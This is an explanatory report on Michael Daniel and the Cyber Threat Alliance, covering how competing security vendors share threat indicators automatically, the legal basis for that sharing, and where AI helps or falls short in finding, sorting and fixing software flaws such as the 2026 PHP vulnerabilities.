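# Michael Daniel on AI, automation and threat-intelligence sharing at the Cyber Threat Alliance

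## Why does Michael Daniel say that competing security companies should share threat data at machine speed?

Michael Daniel, a former White House official, heads the Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA), a non-profit association through which security vendors exchange data about attacks. These vendors sell products or services that detect and block attacks on their customers, and many of CTA's members, including Cisco, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, compete directly. Daniel argues that these companies should share technical data about attacks automatically, because people cannot pass on enough of it fast enough. CTA describes this exchange between computers as sharing at "machine speed". Sharing at human speed means analysts calling, messaging and writing reports for each other.

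### Daniel and the origins of CTA

Daniel came to the subject through budgets and policy. According to Lawfare's profile *Michael Daniel*, he worked from 1995 to 2012 at the Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that draws up the president's budget, where he oversaw funding for the US intelligence agencies. He was then Cybersecurity Coordinator on the National Security Council staff from June 2012 to January 2017, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Biographical Information* (2018). He joined CTA in February 2017 and is still its president and CEO, according to Jarvis (2026) in *Cyber Threat Alliance Welcomes Seceon as Newest Member*, which lists 39 member companies, including the six founders.

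Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks started the alliance in 2014 as a consortium without its own legal identity, and McAfee joined later that year, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Organization Appoints Obama Cyber Advisor As President, Expands Membership*. It incorporated as a separate non-profit in January 2017. In February, the Cyber Threat Alliance (2017) announced Daniel as its first president, Check Point and Cisco as additional founding members, and a new automated platform for sharing threat data.

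### What the companies exchange

Threat intelligence is information about attackers and attacks that helps someone decide how to defend against them. It ranges from a single internet address to a long assessment of what a foreign government's hackers are after. Daniel's argument for sharing at machine speed concerns the more technical data, such as internet addresses.

A clerk at a bank opens an email attachment that looks like an invoice. The bank's security software records the file's hash, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents that identifies it. It also records that the file, once open, contacted an unfamiliar domain name. The hash and the domain name are observables, which are technical facts seen on a computer or network, and they may be harmless. The bank's security vendor then runs the file in isolation and sees it send stored passwords to that domain. Both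 observables are now indicators, because someone has judged them to be signs of malicious activity.

Context is whatever a vendor can attach to an indicator to explain it. In an interview with the security company Forcepoint, Daniel gives as examples the phase of the attack, where a member saw the indicator, and the malware family it seems to belong to. *Threat intelligence Sharing in Practice*, a talk by CTA's chief analytic officer (Jenkins, 2022), adds the dates of first and last sighting and the victim's sector and country. A second vendor that receives only a file's hash can block the file. If it also learns that the victim was a bank and that the file steals passwords, it can tell its banking customers what to look for.

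### From partial sight to automatic protection

Daniel starts from the premise that no security company, however large, sees every threat all of the time, as he said in SiliconANGLE's *Cyber Threat Alliance blows out one candle on its celebratory cake* (2018). Jenkins explains that a vendor sees attacks mainly through its own customers, in the regions where it operates, while attackers move between regions and sectors and hit organisations that use different vendors. In the invented case, the bank's vendor has the file, but the vendor that protects a hospital across the street doesn't get it until the attackers try the hospital.

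Few people in the industry would dispute that each company sees only part of the threat activity. The value of sharing depends on how much their data differs, since two vendors with nearly identical data would gain little from an exchange. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* (2017) gave an early figure, reporting that many members found 40 to 50 percent of the shared data new to them, though the company is a founding member and has an interest in the result.

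Daniel's favourite evidence is WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded payment as it spread around the world in May 2017. Security companies assumed that it arrived by an email they had not caught yet. Daniel got CTA's members, then 14 companies, onto a call, and none of them had seen such an email. They looked elsewhere, and the real route turned out to be a flaw in Windows networking. Daniel told SC Media, a security trade publication, that the call "probably cut 24 to 72 hours off of the response time", but he did not explain how he reached this estimate. The story supports sharing between companies better than it supports sharing at machine speed, because the members learned that nobody had seen an email by talking to each other. A feed of indicators would not have shown this, since it carries only what members have found.

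Daniel argues for sharing by machine because technical threat data has to be used immediately. He made the case most fully in a chapter with Joshua Kenway, then a colleague at CTA, in *Cyber Threats and NATO 2030* (2020), edited by Ertan, Floyd and colleagues. They sort threat intelligence by the decision it informs. An executive may ask whether a new adversary's interest in the industry changes the company's risk, and the answer stays useful for a long time. A firewall must immediately either let a packet of data through or block it. Technical data informs decisions like the firewall's, so Daniel and Kenway class its use as immediate.

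Such data also goes stale because attackers can easily make small changes to malware so that it evades detection, as Daniel testified to Congress in March 2017 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *A Borderless Battle*, 2017). If they alter one character of the false invoice, its hash changes completely, and a vendor that blocks the old hash no longer stops the file. How quickly indicators decay is another empirical question, and Daniel didn't answer it in either place. The value of machine speed depends on the answer. Analysts have plenty of time to email each other about a domain name that attackers keep for a month, while the hash of a file altered for every victim is useless to the next vendor, however fast it is shared. Automation is worthwhile when an indicator remains useful after the first attack, but only for a short time.

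Daniel told the committee that attacks are highly automated and that sharing will not work unless it helps defenders respond with automated defences. He thought the industry was not yet sharing "at network speed and at scale". Attackers' use of AI adds to the pressure to automate, and Palo Alto Networks' *The Challenge of Cybersecurity Frenemies and Collaboration* (2025) cites it as a reason for closer cooperation. By October 2017, Daniel could say in the Cyber Security Weekly Podcast's *Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA) President Michael Daniel in Sydney #AISACON17* that as little as 54 minutes passed between one member detecting a threat and another deploying protection against it. That was the best case, and the typical time might be much longer.

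The volume of data is another reason to automate sharing. In an interview with the data-security company Kiteworks, about five and a half years after CTA began, Daniel said that 325,000 to 375,000 indicators a day passed through the platform. That is roughly four every second, and no team of analysts could read them all, let alone retype them for some thirty other companies. The volume doesn't show that defenders need every indicator, though, because a platform that makes submission easy will attract a great many submissions.

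Daniel's final premise is that few organisations can act on the data, which is why he built his case around vendors. He and Kenway write that most organisations are "lousy at collecting, producing, and consuming technical data" and always will be. A medium-sized manufacturer does not know what to do with a malicious domain name and will never employ enough specialists to find out. The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme offered such data free to ordinary businesses, but few signed up and fewer contributed. Daniel and Kenway would have most of these businesses hire a security provider and take in simpler information themselves, such as warnings and good practice. They would leave the technical exchange to vendors, telecommunications companies, internet providers and some large multinationals, which have the skill for it.

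Security vendors' products update themselves, so, as Daniel told the House committee, the companies can deploy preventive measures automatically to a broad customer base in many sectors. When the bank's vendor shares the hash of the false invoice, the hospital's vendor can add it to its next update, which protects all of that vendor's customers even if nobody at the hospital has heard of the file. Palo Alto Networks' 2017 account called this crossing the "last mile" and gave an example in which one shared sample let a member build protections before attackers reached its customers, preventing successful attacks on 29 organisations. Vendors can clearly distribute protections this way, but one example from a founding member is weak evidence that they do so with shared indicators, in time, and against attacks that their own tools would have missed.

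Daniel told the House committee that sharing was "necessary but not sufficient." He also said in a talk at the RSA Conference, a large security-industry gathering, that information sharing was not going to solve cybersecurity, according to IT World Canada.

### Why a rival would agree

One objection to sharing is that a vendor pays for sensors, laboratories and analysts, then gives the results to competitors that will use them to win its customers. Daniel has openly acknowledged this worry. In his slides for a conference talk, *Leveling Up* (Daniel, 2018), he gives the salesman's view that to sell anything, "we have to know more than the other guy".

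Daniel argues that security companies can share threat data and still compete, because customers do not buy indicators. "Virtually no one really makes their money off of providing threat indicators," he told Palo Alto Networks in August 2025. Customers pay for a product that blocks attacks, good service and a company that understands their industry. Exclusive data is also a weaker selling point than it sounds, because every vendor's data is incomplete. He told SC Media that the sales pitch amounts to "My inadequate pool of data is better than hers." If companies all use the same data, they compete on what they do with it, which Daniel thinks is better for customers too. For this reason, CTA limits itself to sharing data, and its members do not discuss products, prices or future plans at its meetings, a rule that also keeps them within antitrust law.

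Daniel's reply is convincing for a company that makes its money from firewalls and collects indicators as a by-product. It is weaker for a company that sells subscriptions to indicator feeds, an exception he covers only with the word "virtually". He offers no revenue figures, which could settle the claim. Pooling also poses a problem for the best-informed vendor. It may improve every member's product, but it improves the worst-informed member's most, so the leader's advantage shrinks. CTA's rule that members must contribute keeps out companies that only take data, but it cannot make the contributions equal in value.

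Large vendors still joined, which gives the argument some support. Symantec was a founding member, and its chief executive, Greg Clark, said in the 2017 announcement that it had one of the world's largest pools of threat data. But the reason he gave for sharing it was "significant responsibility", and he did not mention competitive gain.

Daniel wants companies to have harder reasons than that to share. He gives six in *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* (Daniel, 2025), an essay for AVAR, a group of anti-malware researchers. The essay mentions CTA's "four years" of experience, so it probably dates from about 2021. Two of the reasons repeat the argument so far, that no company sees all malicious activity and that security comes from acting on information. Two more are about people. Regular exchange makes analysts defend their conclusions against what their peers have observed,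 and it means they already know each other when a crisis comes, instead of "exchanging business cards" in the middle of one. The last two are that no organisation has expertise in every side of cybersecurity, and that customers now demand an approach that cuts across the industry. None of the six shows that sharing must be automated, since a company could accept them all and still put most of its effort into meetings and phone calls. Daniel argues for automation separately in the same essay, saying it is the only way to reach "scope and scale" with technical data.

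Daniel uses the economists' principle of comparative advantage to decide what each party should share. A producer has a comparative advantage in whatever it gives up least to make, even if someone else could make everything more efficiently. Daniel and Kenway apply the principle mostly to dividing work between government and industry. A government agency can collect file hashes, but vendors collect them at least as well, and analysts the agency assigns to hashes are unavailable for work that requires a state's intelligence and police powers, such as identifying who is behind an attack or warning a particular target. Daniel told Kiteworks that CTA had yet to receive a technical indicator from the government that no member already had. Governments can add context, for example by explaining that one indicator matters more than another because the group behind it is targeting the recipient's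 sector.

The principle applies less well among the vendors themselves. It suits a specialist such as Dragos, which protects industrial control systems and belonged to CTA when Daniel spoke to SC Media. He pointed out that attackers reuse their tools, so what Dragos finds in a factory may turn up later in a hospital. Two general antivirus companies that collect the same kinds of malware from different customers have no such division of labour. They gain from each other because they look in different places, which is the argument's first premise, and how much they gain depends on how much their data overlaps.

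In his AVAR essay, Daniel asserts that "we already know that sharing makes companies more competitive". His own observations don't fit that claim well. The 2018 slides list, among the obstacles to sharing, that its return on investment is hard to measure directly. Seven years later he told Palo Alto Networks that sharing is typically somebody's fifth or sixth priority, and that where it works, an executive has usually insisted on it. He attributes the reluctance mostly to culture and law, and only in small part to technology. He may be right, but executives may also give sharing a low priority because they have looked for the competitive gain in their accounts and not found it.

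## How does the Cyber Threat Alliance's sharing work?

CTA members' computers exchange indicators around the clock through a common platform. Their analysts also show each other unpublished research and confer during large attacks. The malicious domain from the bank clerk's false invoice illustrates how the platform works.

### A domain's route from one vendor to another

The bank's vendor has found the domain that is receiving stolen passwords. To share this with a competitor's computer, the vendor has to describe the finding in a form that software can read. An analyst could word the same finding in many ways, and the receiving software would have to interpret each one. CTA instead uses STIX, an open standard format for describing threat intelligence. OASIS, a standards body, publishes STIX along with TAXII, a protocol for sending STIX data over encrypted web connections. STIX breaks a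 finding into objects and the relationships between them. Here, one object would hold the domain name as an indicator, with the date from which to treat it as malicious. Another would describe the password-stealing program, and a relationship object would record that the domain indicates the program.

The vendor then adds context, which can include the attacker's technique as listed in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The vendor leaves out the bank's name because CTA discourages members from sharing details of victims. Neil Jenkins, CTA's chief analytic officer, described this policy in CyberScoop's *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it*.

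The vendor submits all this under its own name, since CTA accepts no anonymous submissions. Jenkins explains the rule by saying that members must stand by what they share. If the domain turns out to belong to a harmless accounting firm, the other members know which vendor made the mistake and can be more suspicious of its next submission.

An algorithm scores the submission. Daniel gave the weights in Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017). An observable new to the platform earned five points, each piece of context earned ten, and every member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. The domain with four pieces of context would have earned 45 points, so the vendor would have needed 223 such submissions a day, or 2,000 new domains without context. Daniel expected the algorithm to become more sophisticated, and he later told SC Media that CTA grades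 members' submissions weekly, so these figures describe the platform's first year. The current weights do not appear to be public.

Jenkins says that the scoring encourages members to share promptly and to supply context. Under the 2017 weights, a second vendor that submitted the same domain a day later would have earned nothing for the domain itself, and a vendor that supplied context for its indicators could meet the quota with far fewer of them. But the weights did not account for the effort needed to produce each kind of context. The date of a first sighting, which software records automatically, earned the same ten points as the name of the group behind the attack, which can take analysts weeks to establish. Daniel said that CTA would adjust the weights as it learned which kinds of context its members found most useful.

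Only members that score above the threshold can use the shared data. The rule is meant to stop free riding. Palo Alto Networks said in 2017 that in many sharing groups, large companies supply most of the data and small ones mostly consume it, which leads to resentment. The alliance's original, cruder entry requirement was that each member share 1,000 unique malware samples a day, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, which compared this with the estimated one million new samples that attackers produced daily. The founding companies' chief executives concluded that a thousand was not very significant.

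Daniel told SC Media that CTA could expel a freeloader but had never had to. That may be because the rule works or because the threshold is low. A vendor with automated tools would have had little trouble reaching the 2017 threshold. Brown (2026) reports in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* that Trinity Cyber, a member that inspects internet traffic for threats, contributes several thousand indicators a week. At the 2017 weights, a company that sent 4,000 new indicators a week would have needed fewer than two pieces of context on each to meet the threshold.

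The hospital's vendor has met its quota, so it receives the domain. In 2017 each member held its own copy of the database, which updated every five minutes by default. The vendor still has to decide whether to trust the entry. Brown stresses that recipients need to understand the evidence, its limits and its relevance to their own defences. The vendor might check that the domain is not a popular legitimate site and search its customers' traffic for it. If the domain passes, the vendor adds it to the list that its products download, and the hospital's firewall blocks the next attempt to connect.

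Palo Alto Networks said that CTA's platform performs this last step by configuring members' products automatically. Daniel told Computerworld Australia that members are responsible for integrating the data into their own products, which is more plausible, since a vendor is unlikely to let an outside database reconfigure its customers' firewalls. Jenkins writes that members turn shared indicators into protections and deploy them worldwide "in a matter of minutes." Palo Alto Networks contrasts this with sharing groups whose members must each read a warning and act on it themselves, which it says takes many organisations days or weeks. Neither Jenkins nor Palo Alto Networks offers measurements for the comparison.

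Both membership and volume have grown. Daniel counted 12 members in autumn 2017, which is hard to reconcile with the 14 he later remembered from the time of WannaCry that May. He reported 16 in May 2018, in his Senate testimony *Defending Against Cyber Threats* (Daniel, 2018), and 32 in February 2021, in his House testimony *Homeland Cybersecurity* (Daniel, 2021). The 2026 list has 39. CTA had 26 members when it announced its 100 millionth shared observable, so it probably reached that total between the two hearings. By 2022 the total was nearly 300 million, according to Jenkins, the latest figure available. The monthly rate is less certain. Jenkins wrote in CyberScoop of more than 3.5 million indicators a month, about a third of the rate Daniel gave Kiteworks. The figures may differ because sharing grew or because the two counted different things.

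### Four levels of information

Jenkins blames some of the disappointment with information sharing on the habit of treating all threat information as technical data. CTA sorts threat information into four levels, and his 2022 talk explains who uses each level and for what purpose.

| Level | Example | Main users | Typical decision | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | File hashes, internet addresses | Security vendors, network providers | Should the firewall let this packet through? | Immediate |
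| Tactical | Details of a specific or impending attack | Network defenders | Should we change a security setting today? | Short term |
| Operational | Types of malware, attackers' tools and methods | Senior security staff | How often should we install software fixes? | Medium term |
| Strategic | Changes in the overall risk | Executives | Does a new adversary change our risk? | Long term |

The false invoice could produce information at every level. The domain is technical information. A warning that the same group is emailing false invoices to banks this week is tactical, and an explanation of how its program steals passwords and how to stop it is operational. A report that the group has moved from robbing shops to robbing banks would be strategic, and might lead a bank's board to spend more on security.

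Technical data suits automation because it informs simple decisions that machines make. Strategic information needs people to write the assessment and people at the receiving company to weigh it against other concerns. The middle levels need both software and people. Software can pass on the ATT&CK entry for a technique, but a warning to a particular bank is of little use unless it reaches someone there who believes it and has the authority to act.

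CTA's platform works almost entirely at the technical level. Palo Alto Networks wrote in 2017 that members would exchange "adversary playbooks" instead of single indicators. A playbook describes the full sequence of steps an attacker tends to reuse, so a defender who misses one step can still stop the next. But five years later, Jenkins described the platform's traffic as mainly raw data, "just barely getting into the Information level". His team of analysts develops CTA's playbooks from the data the platform collects.

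### Early sharing and the VPNFilter case

When findings need explanation or careful timing, CTA members show each other the research before publishing it, so that all of them can prepare protections. CTA calls this early sharing. The practice began with VPNFilter, malware that infected more than 500,000 routers and other network devices in at least 54 countries. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence team, found that the attackers could use it to steal passwords or permanently disable the devices. New infections jumped on 8 and 17 May 2018, almost all of them in Ukraine, and Talos concluded that an attack was close. Talos was already working with the FBI, and it then told CTA's members too.

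Publishing the research would have warned the attackers along with everyone else. Matt Olney, a manager at Talos, said his company's biggest worry was that the hackers would respond by setting off the destructive part of the malware (Marks, 2019, *Top cybersecurity companies are pooling their intel to stop cyberattacks*). So the parties acted together on 23 May, when the FBI seized a domain the attackers used to control the devices, Cisco published its findings, and CTA's members told their customers how to protect themselves.

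Timing mattered more than speed in this case. If Talos had put its indicators into the automated feed as soon as it had them, members' products might have started blocking VPNFilter at once, and the attackers might have noticed. Early sharing relies on members not acting on information right away, and a feed built to update every five minutes is poorly suited to that.

It is hard to say how much CTA contributed to the outcome. The seizure cut the attackers off from the infected devices and would have done so without the alliance. Routers rarely run antivirus software, as Talos points out, so members' products could block the malware on networks they guarded but could not clean most of the devices. Talos also concedes that nobody will ever know exactly what attack the operation averted.

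By May 2019 members had received advance warnings about roughly a dozen state-linked hacking groups, Jenkins told Marks. One warning covered Symantec's research on a China-linked group that had allegedly repurposed the US National Security Agency's hacking tools. Members usually circulate a draft 24 to 72 hours before publication, and Jenkins's CyberScoop article counted more than 215 reports and blog posts shared this way. Daniel told Marks that security companies and the government can together hamper attackers much more than the government can alone. If dozens of companies start blocking an attacker's tools on the day the research is published, the attacker has less time to replace them.

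Early sharing depends on trust, because any recipient could leak a draft or publish its own version first. Jenkins says members usually build on one another's research and help with publication instead. Brown says Trinity Cyber's analysts use the drafts to look for the same techniques in the traffic they inspect, and that the most useful part is sometimes a question they had not thought to ask.

With VPNFilter, one company knew a great deal and chose when to tell the other members. The WannaCry call in 2017 instead depended on every member's answer. Daniel told Computerworld Australia that the threat-intelligence teams could compare notes "in a way they were not able to do before". He also said CTA had given them a common language for discussing the problem.

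### What members hold back and what machines ignore

Jenkins wrote in his 2022 slides that "No CTA member shares everything they have" and that CTA does not expect them to. One reason is that some customers do not allow their vendor to share malware samples from their networks, and some vendors cannot see the data that their products collect on a customer's premises. Ransomware samples and evidence from investigations are especially hard to share.

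To protect victims' identities, some members share an indicator only after they have seen it at several customers. This caution is reasonable, but it excludes indicators from the attacks that other vendors are least likely to have seen. If the criminals had registered the domain to attack only one bank, that bank's vendor might never have submitted it. Waiting can also delay sharing indicators of a widespread attack until it reaches a second or third victim.

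Other obstacles are inside the companies. Jenkins describes vendors whose teams keep their data separate, so connecting to one team's database doesn't provide what another team knows. Automated sharing also needs maintenance, which it often doesn't get. He says settings from three years ago are probably wrong today, and members should keep checking their confidence levels, adding new sources and updating the types of context they send. He compares the right approach to how his wife treats their smart thermostat, which she mostly trusts but adjusts when it is "being kind of dumb".

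He found that automated systems often ignore the context that members spend time producing and that the scoring rewards. Gathering context can also slow sharing down, most of all when members try to establish who was behind an attack. Jenkins's partial answer is that some decisions, such as a firewall's, don't need context. It does help analysts narrow an enormous amount of data to the part that matters to their customers. A single score cannot easily serve both uses. If most recipients only use submissions to block threats, the 2017 scoring gave too much weight to context and too little to speed.

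Some incidents yield no useful indicators, and a vendor that receives an indicator may have no way to use it. Jenkins concludes that automation also needs trust and collaboration, which he admits are difficult to scale. He advises writing sharing into people's job descriptions and judging their performance on it.

### The law behind the sharing

Vendors' contracts with customers limit what they may share, and antitrust and privacy law might limit it further if Congress had not made an exception. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the Act allows companies to share threat information voluntarily with the government and with each other. Companies that follow its rules are protected from liability, including under antitrust law, which matters to CTA because its members compete directly. According to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity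 Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*, the Act also exempts the information companies give the government from public-records requests and restricts how regulators may use it. Without that restriction, a regulator could use a company's report of an attack as evidence against the company. Jenkins writes that CTA "benefits greatly" from these protections.

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. Its protections lapsed for six weeks that autumn and again from the end of January to early February 2026, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). The next extension ran to 30 September 2026, and a stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). In early December 2026 the Act is therefore still in force, but it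 is due to expire within days.

A longer renewal of the information-sharing law has support in both parties. The House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include a ban on government pressure over what people post on social media.

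Daniel argued for renewal in February 2025, seven months before the Act first expired. By October 2026 he wanted a medium-term extension of the existing text to give Congress time to update it for AI, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He thinks the current definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI. But he would "absolutely" add new ones for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of an AI model on the original's answers.

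He also told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing during the year without a long-term law. Yet 35 business groups told Congress in a November letter, quoted by Starks, that the speed of sharing "depends on the legal certainty" of the Act. CTA's members already had their software, agreements and habits in place, and may have expected each lapse to be short. Any damage would be among companies that never started to share, and Daniel says only that the uncertainty has possibly discouraged some of them.

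## Where does Daniel think AI helps defenders, and where does it fall short?

Daniel has said more about where AI falls short for defenders than about where it helps them. He spoke about this most fully in October 2026, after AI tools had helped researchers find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that 70 percent of websites use, by some estimates. He said criminals can now exploit a newly published flaw within hours or days, and that many of the flaws AI tools report are not real or not urgent.

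### From driverless cars to software flaws

In his early years at CTA, Daniel spoke about AI in general rather than its use in cyber defence. In an undated interview, Lavinder, a reporter at the Cipher Brief, asked him whether machines could develop something like human intuition. He distinguished specific AI, built for a single task such as recommending products or driving a car, from general AI with the abilities of a human brain. He thought general AI was "probably more like 30 to 40 years in the future" and was not sure work on specific AI would lead to it. Language models have since blurred this distinction, because the same model can draft a letter and search a program for flaws.

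*Frenemies With Benefits*, a Palo Alto Networks podcast episode from July 2025, is billed as covering AI's impact on defences, but Daniel never mentions AI in the transcript. He does describe how CTA's members have agreed to discuss a flaw in a competitor's product: they tell the competitor before publishing, avoid sensational claims and concentrate on how attackers use the flaw. He reasons that all software has flaws, so a company that mocks a rival will later be in the same position. The agreement will matter more if AI tools find more flaws in everyone's products.

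By October 2026 Daniel was discussing AI as a practical problem, both in his call for new legal definitions and in his comments on PHP. But there is no sign that he had changed his mind about general AI.

### The PHP flaws

In *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, Krazit (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Calif found the flaws in August 2026. They were working through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to otherwise restricted cybersecurity models. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later verified the findings.

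Other accounts differ on who found the flaws. NPR's *Hacking attempts rise after flaws found in program* (2026) says Wiz discovered them using OpenAI's technology. Superpower Daily, an AI news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model helped identify one flaw and that Wiz found both independently. If separate teams did find the same flaw within a couple of months, attackers with similar tools might have found it too. OpenAI knows of no attacker who found it first, but cannot rule that out.

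The flaws could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Wiz warned that attackers could take over servers, steal data and deface websites, and the PHP project said that every installation serving web requests was at risk. PHP's maintainers led two months of work on fixes while industry partners prepared protections. The companies involved tried to keep the flaws secret until the fixes were ready because, as Krazit explains, current AI models can quickly produce an exploit for a newly discovered flaw. CTA shares information early for the same reason.

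Simon and Roose (2026), in *AI found the flaw. Hackers found the leak*, report that news of the flaws leaked and hackers tried to exploit them. Booth (2026), in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*, also reports a surge in attempted attacks as details spread online. Many sites went offline as a precaution before the fixes came out. On 21 October the PHP project told users to install updates for the four versions it still supports, and companies and governments rushed to do so. The project no longer updates older versions, so operators of sites running them had to move to a newer version or hope that a vendor had adapted the fix, since temporary measures gave only partial protection.

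In the 2025 podcast, Daniel said CTA's members respect the embargo on early research because everyone knows that a company that broke it would be "toast". Speaking of partnerships with government, he also said that collaboration gets harder as a group grows and eventually becomes almost impossible. Volunteers, an AI company, several security companies and their partners had to keep the PHP secret for two months, with no such membership to lose if they leaked it.

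Lee (2026), in *PHP vulnerabilities*, counts the discovery and repair of the flaws as a victory for defenders. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked six weeks after the advisory whether the industry had overreacted to these and other flaws found by AI that month. Lee has the stronger argument about the discovery, since defenders had fixes ready on the day of the announcement and would have had none if attackers had found the flaws first. Whether every site needed to go offline is a separate question. A surge in attempted attacks shows that criminals acted quickly, but not that they broke in, and a shop that closes its website for a day loses that day's sales whether or not it would have been breached.

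### Triage

Superpower Daily published a summary of Daniel's reading of the episode on 25 October, paraphrasing him throughout. Daniel sees speed as the bigger change. Getting from a published flaw to a demonstration exploit and then to criminal use once took months, and can now take hours or days. But he saw no evidence that the share of flaws attackers exploit, which he put at about 5 to 6 percent, had grown.

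Other reports support him on speed. Hido Cohen of the security company Dream said his team saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed and then use it against government customers, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike found that in the first half of 2026 attackers exploited, within 48 hours, 88 percent of flaws with a public proof of concept (a published demonstration of the attack), according to Inquirer Technology's *Cyberattacks are getting faster as AI helps hackers scale* (2026). Both companies sell protection, and Cohen's example is a single case, but "hours or days" fairly describes how quickly attackers can now exploit a flaw.

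Daniel's 5 to 6 percent covers all flaws, while CrowdStrike's 88 percent covers only those with a public demonstration. At 6 percent, 60 of every 1,000 flaws are exploited, so both figures can be true of the same flaws only if no more than about 68 of the 1,000 have a public demonstration. That seems low, given how readily researchers publish demonstrations. CrowdStrike may have counted only flaws that its analysts were tracking, or the exploited share may have risen since Daniel's figure was established. His "no evidence" is also weaker than it sounds, since attackers have had little time to exploit flaws found in 2026, and defenders don't notice every attack.

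If Daniel's figure is right, attackers will exploit 50 to 60 of every 1,000 flaws. If the number is 55, a company that treats all 1,000 as emergencies will rush out 945 fixes that could have waited. Suppose the company instead uses a tool that catches 90 percent of the flaws attackers will exploit and wrongly marks 10 percent of the others as urgent. The tool will mark about 144 flaws as urgent. Attackers will exploit roughly a third of those, plus five or six that the tool missed.

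Now suppose AI triples the number of flaws to 3,000 and the dangerous share stays the same. The urgent list grows to about 430, and the tool misses 16 or 17 dangerous flaws. Even a tool that raised no false alarms would send the company about 150 urgent flaws, more than its entire list before the increase. A steady share would therefore still mean more attacks. But the share could fall if attackers have no time for the extra flaws, or if defenders fix them before anyone else hears of them, as the PHP project tried to do.

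These calculations assume that every reported flaw is real. Daniel says that many AI-generated findings are false, and that others concern software that is not exposed to the internet. SANS, a security training organisation, reported in 2026 that AI had helped some organisations fix critical flaws, but that an influx of unchecked findings had been counterproductive for others. If half the reports are false, defenders must check 2,000 reports to find 1,000 real flaws, and only about one report in 36 describes a flaw that attackers will use.

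PHP's own maintainers had this problem while they were preparing the October fixes. In September, the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, announced that it had taken on a developer for a short period to work on fixes that would make PHP more robust but did not address security vulnerabilities (PHP Foundation, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, 2026). The foundation called these fixes useful, partly because they prevent future reports, but said that handling them took up a lot of the maintainers' time. Sandle (2026), in *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity's new AI paradox*, draws the same conclusion as Michael Daniel, that the harder problem increasingly comes after someone has found a flaw.

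Software can do some of the sorting. A program can check whether a company runs the affected version and whether its server is reachable from the internet, and for PHP those two answers would have settled most cases. It is harder to judge whether a reported flaw is real, or what else would break if the server went down. Daniel's complaint is about AI that finds flaws. The summary does not give his view on using AI to sort them, though his argument suggests AI would help most there.

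### Correlation

In these interviews, Daniel doesn't give his view on using AI for correlation, which means linking separate observations to the same attacker, tool or campaign. His favourite example of correlation, the WannaCry call, relied on people talking to each other.

Correlation often begins with extracting facts from written reports. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) tested three leading language models of the time on this task, using 350 threat-intelligence reports. The models did not perform well enough on reports of realistic length, gave inconsistent answers and were overconfident. Giving them a few examples or extra training helped only partly.

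The overconfidence is the most worrying result for a group like CTA. If a model marks a wrong answer as certain rather than doubtful, the answer may go into the shared data without an analyst checking it. The models in the experiment are now well out of date, so its error rates are a poor guide to current models, but its method is still useful. A vendor could give a current model the same report several times and see whether it names the same attacker each time.

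### Response

Daniel's clearest advice on response is about software updates, which companies usually test before installing because an update may break something else. He says companies now have less time to test them, and may have to accept more risk from updates to reduce the risk of attack.

Suppose a hospital's appointments website runs on PHP, and an update has a 2 percent chance of taking the site down for a day, which would cost $50,000. Installing the update untested has an expected cost of $1,000. A week of testing would remove that risk, but a break-in during the week would cost $1 million, so testing is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in that week is below 0.1 percent. A chance that low was plausible when criminals needed months to use a new flaw, but it is much less plausible when they are already trying it on websites everywhere. The same calculation favours testing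 updates to a program that nobody can reach from the internet, so Daniel's advice works only for companies that have done their triage.

Most companies are far slower than this. Their median time to fix critical flaws rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, according to Verizon data cited by Axios. An attacker who needs nine hours to build an exploit would have about six weeks to use it against the median company. Slow approval only partly explains the delay. In a November 2026 letter, US senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote that testing and installing fixes across connected systems can take weeks or months and may disrupt essential services (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). Palmer (2026) writes in *The Unwanted Cybersecurity Awareness Month Gift* that the PHP episode showed how much of the internet runs on old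 technology. Faster approval does not help a site whose version of PHP has no update.

These delays raise the question of whether people should still approve each response. Cohen told Axios that nine hours "is faster than most patch approval processes even convene." In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, Otto (2026) reports that Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, and two other security leaders said in March 2026 that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. If they are right, a company that waits for a committee is in effect choosing to stay exposed. But if many AI findings are false, as Daniel says, a system that responded to all of them without human approval would cause frequent unnecessary outages.

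Daniel wants shared indicators to trigger automated defences, but he does not say in any of these interviews whether he would let an AI system choose a response without a person's approval. In the 2025 podcast, he argued that the four days US regulators give listed companies to report a serious incident is too short. He recalled government incidents in which his colleagues still did not know after two weeks which agency the attack had affected or whether it involved 40,000 people or 50,000. They needed a month or two to understand properly what had happened. AI might have sped up the counting, but a system that had to act in the first hour would have had to rely on the same unclear information.

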